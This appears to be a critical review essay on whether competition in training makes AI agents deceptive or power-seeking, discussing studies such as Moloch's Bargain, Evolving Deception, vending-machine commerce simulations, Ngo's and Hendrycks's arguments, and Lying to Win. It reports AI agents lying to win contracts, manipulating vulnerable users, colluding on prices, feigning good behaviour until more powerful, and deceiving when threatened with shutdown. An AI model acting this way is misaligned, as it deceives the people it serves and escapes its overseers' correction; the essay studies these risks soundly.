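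The sequence depended on the environment. When Baker and colleagues varied the arena less between games, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes just carried boxes as shields. The researchers also got agents to move boxes without competition, by giving them a bonus for reaching situations they had rarely seen. These agents moved the boxes a lot when the bonus was based only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it also covered other details, such as rotation and speed. Competition gave agents a reason to use the boxes without anyone having to choose which details to reward.

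### Did the skills transfer?

Baker and colleagues then trained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks and compared them with agents that had learned from the exploration bonus and with networks that had no earlier training.

| Task | Hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Remember how many boxes moved out of sight on each side | slightly worse than the exploration agents |
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | slightly better than both |
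| Discover the right order for locking four boxes | slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | same final score as untrained networks, but slightly slower to learn |

The last result is the most surprising, since hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were too entangled for further training to reuse easily. The agents seem to have learned to build shelters in hide-and-seek without gaining a general ability to build them.

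This is only weak evidence against the idea that the agents had also acquired a general drive to build shelters or hoard objects, because the tests measured abilities, not goals. Each new task came with its own reward, and the researchers reset the final layer of every network before training it. A test of goals would leave the agents unchanged and, for example, put hiders in an arena without seekers. If the hiders still locked away the ramps, they would not be responding to an actual threat, though they might be acting out of habit.

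### Competing for an audience

Language models can learn unwanted behaviour in a similar way. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

For each source, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, chose the one they preferred. Training then made the majority's choice more likely by minimizing

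L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m | a)]

where a is the source, m is the preferred version together with the reasoning that led to it, and π_θ(m | a) is the probability that the model gives to m. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two versions.

El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new sources per task. After training with text feedback, the models beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons. The table gives the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o found each problem before and after this training.

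| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitch | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist language in a speech | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Unsupported figures in a speech | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Unsupported figures in a post | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in a post | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Most of the problems became more common, but usually by a percentage point or two. The headline figure of 188.6% more disinformation on social media refers to Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's rate fell. The 39.6% rise for Qwen's sales pitches means that the number of misleading pitches went from nine to about 13 out of 1,024.

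The headline comparisons for sales and elections also combine results from different training runs. In the abstract, for example, the 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama trained with text feedback, while the 22.3% increase in disinformation comes from Qwen trained with the simpler method.

"Disinformation" here means only that a message contained numbers that were not in its source. In one example, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article gave it as at least 78. The sales check covered unfair or deceptive practices more generally. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

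El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of personality. Across both models and both training methods, problems increased in 18 of 20 comparisons for the original audience and 13 of 20 for the new one. Misleading pitches and populist language increased in every comparison. With the new audience, on average, unsupported figures in speeches didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

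Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56% of 925 choices, almost exactly the rate in the simulation.

### Rivalry or approval?

*Moloch's Bargain* presents these results as an effect of competition, but they may come from training models to win approval. The same model wrote both versions of each message, and it had no way to make one version win by undermining the other. The training favoured whichever version the audience liked better. A natural control would be to train another model on the audience's ratings of single messages, but El and Zou report no such control.

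Other work suggests that models can learn to manipulate users from approval alone, without competing against a rival. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on simulated user feedback, of the kind that real users give with a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

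Competition between companies could still matter, because it affects which rewards they choose. Businesses have reasons to train models for sales or attention, and El and Zou worry that this will lead to a race to the bottom. Companies can also refuse certain uses. OpenAI's service blocked El and Zou from training GPT-4o mini on the election task, though it accepted the other two tasks.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid against each other for a client's contract in each of 50 scenarios. Bidders knew their own true abilities, but the client saw only their public statements. After one session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own strategy, without any change to the underlying model.

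When the instructions didn't mention deception, this revision raised six models' win rates from 2–10% to 20–48%. The share of turns containing deception also rose for every model, from 36–64% to 48–78%. But the agents lied at least once in 84–94% of sessions even before the revision, so the experience strengthened an existing tendency.

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once it is common, no rare alternative can spread. A single revision can't establish this, because no population reproduced and no one tested whether an honest variant could spread among deceptive ones. Agents could also win when the researchers told them to revise their strategies towards honesty. With this guidance, Gemini won every contract. It lied in fewer turns than agents without the guidance, but made more false claims in total.

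Strategies revised towards deception transferred better than those revised towards honesty. On nine new scenarios, Gemini and Qwen won every time with strategies revised towards deception, while Qwen won 67% of the time with its strategy revised towards honesty. This supports the idea that lying is a widely useful way to win when the client can't check claims. The result might differ if the client could check them or remember who had lied before.

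Models also make false statements to rivals without special training to win. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied simulations in which language models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year. The agents shared customers and could email one another. Of 2,583 emails, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats.

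About 65% of these problem emails contained false factual claims, many of which may have been mistakes. The models' recorded reasoning was available for 218 of the problem emails. It confirmed a bad intention in only 33 of them, and in none of the 131 with false claims. But the researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning, so they could have missed some bad intentions.

About 21% of the problem emails involved collusion, such as proposals to fix prices. The game between the sellers isn't zero-sum, because both can gain by cooperating to charge customers more. Less hostility between agents can therefore be worse for people outside the game.

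The odds that an email was problematic were 1.65 times as high if the other agent had recently sent a problematic one. This correlation fits the idea that agents respond to one another's conduct, but doesn't prove it. Li and colleagues also compared models in competition with the same models running a business alone, but only on operational results such as profit, so it remains unknown whether the models were more honest without rivals.

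### The case for expecting dangerous goals

The experiments so far mostly show how agents behave, but Ngo's *Shaping safer goals* explains how competition might lead to lasting motivations. Suppose developers train agents in a large simulated world where they compete for virtual food. The agents might invent ways to communicate, form coalitions or learn how their world works, although they are rewarded only for getting food. Ngo expects these general skills to be the main reason for training agents this way.

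But some motivations could also be useful in almost every situation. Ngo's examples are the motivations to gather resources and to build coalitions. Training would repeatedly reinforce them, and a short period of later training on useful work might not remove them.

Ngo illustrates this with an agent that has learned to value resources for their own sake and then trains to run a company. The agent could give up that goal, or it could infer that it will gather the most resources in the long run by behaving well until it has more power. Both would look the same during training. Ngo considers the second more likely because it takes only one new inference, while the first requires training to undo a goal it had long reinforced.

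Ngo's argument is about how an agent gets its goals, whereas the argument about the coffee-fetching robot starts with a robot that already has one.

Hide-and-seek supports the first part of the argument, since agents learned to control objects without being directly rewarded for it, but it offers little support for the second. The agents' shelter-building didn't help them much even on a similar task, so their skills were not the kind of general-purpose traits Ngo has in mind. However, their networks were tiny by current standards, with about 1.6 million parameters, and larger networks might generalise better.

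The order of training also matters. Ngo points out that language models are trained first on text prediction and then with reinforcement learning, while the argument is about agents that compete from the beginning. If early training has the most lasting influence, competition added late should shape a language model's basic motivations less than competition from the start would. But this holds only if the later training is short compared with the earlier training, and developers now use much more reinforcement learning than when Ngo wrote.

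Ngo ranks four ways of training AI from safest to most dangerous: answering questions, limited tasks such as games, general tasks in large simulations, and competition with other agents. Ngo also guesses that the more dangerous ones are the easiest ways to reach general intelligence. One proposal is therefore to start with competition and move to safer training once the agent is capable enough. This works only if the agent then loses its competitive motivations, and Ngo considers that very uncertain.

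Another proposal is to give agents human instructions throughout their training in the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying. The instructions would often conflict with what the agents already wanted, so that obedience would become a motivation of its own. One objection is that agents that care about resources or their own survival could learn to obey only to get those things. Ngo accepts this concern but hopes that starting the instructions early would help. The series describes all its proposals as speculative brainstorming.

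### Selection for selfishness

Dan Hendrycks's argument, which Boudry and Friederich criticise, concerns competition outside training. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) reasons as follows:

1. Competition and the pursuit of power may weaken safety measures, so that forces resembling natural selection determine which AI agents survive.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. It can also produce cooperation, as in ants, but AI development lacks the conditions for this.
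3. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish, with no motivation to cooperate with humans.

Hendrycks adds that AI systems can become selfish without anyone designing them to be, and that making some systems safe doesn't remove the danger if others spread more successfully.

The last step depends on what "selfish" means. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI system acts selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent successors that are harder for humans to understand, even if it has no wish for influence. A gene can be selfish in the same sense, without wanting anything.

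Selection for effects like these could be dangerous in itself, because people might gradually lose control to systems that have no desire to take it. But such selection doesn't show that the systems lack any motivation to cooperate with humans, and claims about motivation need separate evidence. For example, a company might choose a system because it is helpful, and the system's wide use might still extend AI's influence.

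The leagues give the argument limited support, because their designers chose the payoffs and the rules for copying. In the apple-gathering game, for instance, selection based on the group's success favoured cooperation. Hendrycks could reply that a market has no single designer who sets the payoffs for everyone, and that the people who do set payoffs may be under pressure to put success first.

### Deception, honesty and the rules of the game

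Some zero-sum games reward deception even in equilibrium. In a simple form of poker, two players each put one coin in the pot. The first player draws a winning or losing card with equal probability and, without showing it, can bet another coin. If the first player bets, the second can either fold and lose one coin or match the bet and play for two. Otherwise, the card decides who wins one coin.

A first player with a winning card should bet. The question is how often to bluff by also betting with a losing card:

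- If the first player never bluffs, the second folds whenever there is a bet. The first player wins one coin with good cards and loses one with bad cards, for an average of zero.
- If the first player always bluffs, the second matches every bet. Each player wins or loses two coins, and the average is again zero.
- If the first player bluffs with a third of losing cards, the first player gains a third of a coin on average, whether the second player folds or matches.

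Reinforcement learning on this game would favour some bluffing, because hidden information makes it profitable. But the equilibrium strategy is to bluff at a fixed rate, which doesn't require modelling the particular opponent or exploiting their weaknesses. A policy that learned this strategy would not necessarily lie in other settings.

An agent rewarded for exploiting weak players, as in *AlphaExploitem*, has more need to model other players, because different players have different weaknesses. ROA-Star's training encouraged such modelling directly. A good teammate also has to anticipate what others will do, so this skill doesn't by itself indicate a harmful goal.

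Designers can create contests that reward honesty. In debate training, models argue against each other in front of a judge. Each can gain by exposing the other's errors, so false claims become risky if the judge can recognise a good rebuttal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that such training reduced reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing what the designers intended) in models that learned from AI feedback. However, a judge that is easy to mislead would reward misleading arguments.

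### Does competition reward survival?

In most leagues, an agent's reward doesn't depend on whether the trainer keeps or copies it. In AlphaStar, for example, the trainer reset a main exploiter after it succeeded, erasing everything it had learned. An agent rewarded for keeping its current parameters would have had a reason to play worse, but the exploiters' rewards depended only on the games.

In Capture the Flag, losing agents risked being replaced, so selection could favour traits that kept an agent in the population. But agents could affect the trainer's decision only through their ratings, and the risk of replacement did not affect the gradient. Selection therefore favoured skill at the game rather than other ways of protecting an agent's network.

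StarCraft II and Core War both reward survival within the game, which is different from an agent preserving its own parameters. Whether an agent would extend the first kind of self-preservation to the second depends on how its goals generalise. An agent that had never encountered its parameters as something it could protect would have had no opportunity to learn to protect them.

Language models learn from human writing that computers can be switched off. *Lying to Win* (2026) tested whether three models would cheat in a game under different instructions. None of them deceived when there was no threat, and telling them what counted as losing raised deception to at most 1.28% of games. When the instructions threatened the models with shutdown, deception rose to 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Qwen-3-235B, while GPT-4o still never deceived.

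The threat of shutdown had a much larger effect than the prospect of defeat, at least for two of the models. The experiment changed only the instructions, so it doesn't show how competition during training would affect the models. But it suggests that a model can act as if it wants to survive even if it never trained in a league that rewards survival. It might have learned this from human text, which is full of people and characters trying to stay alive.
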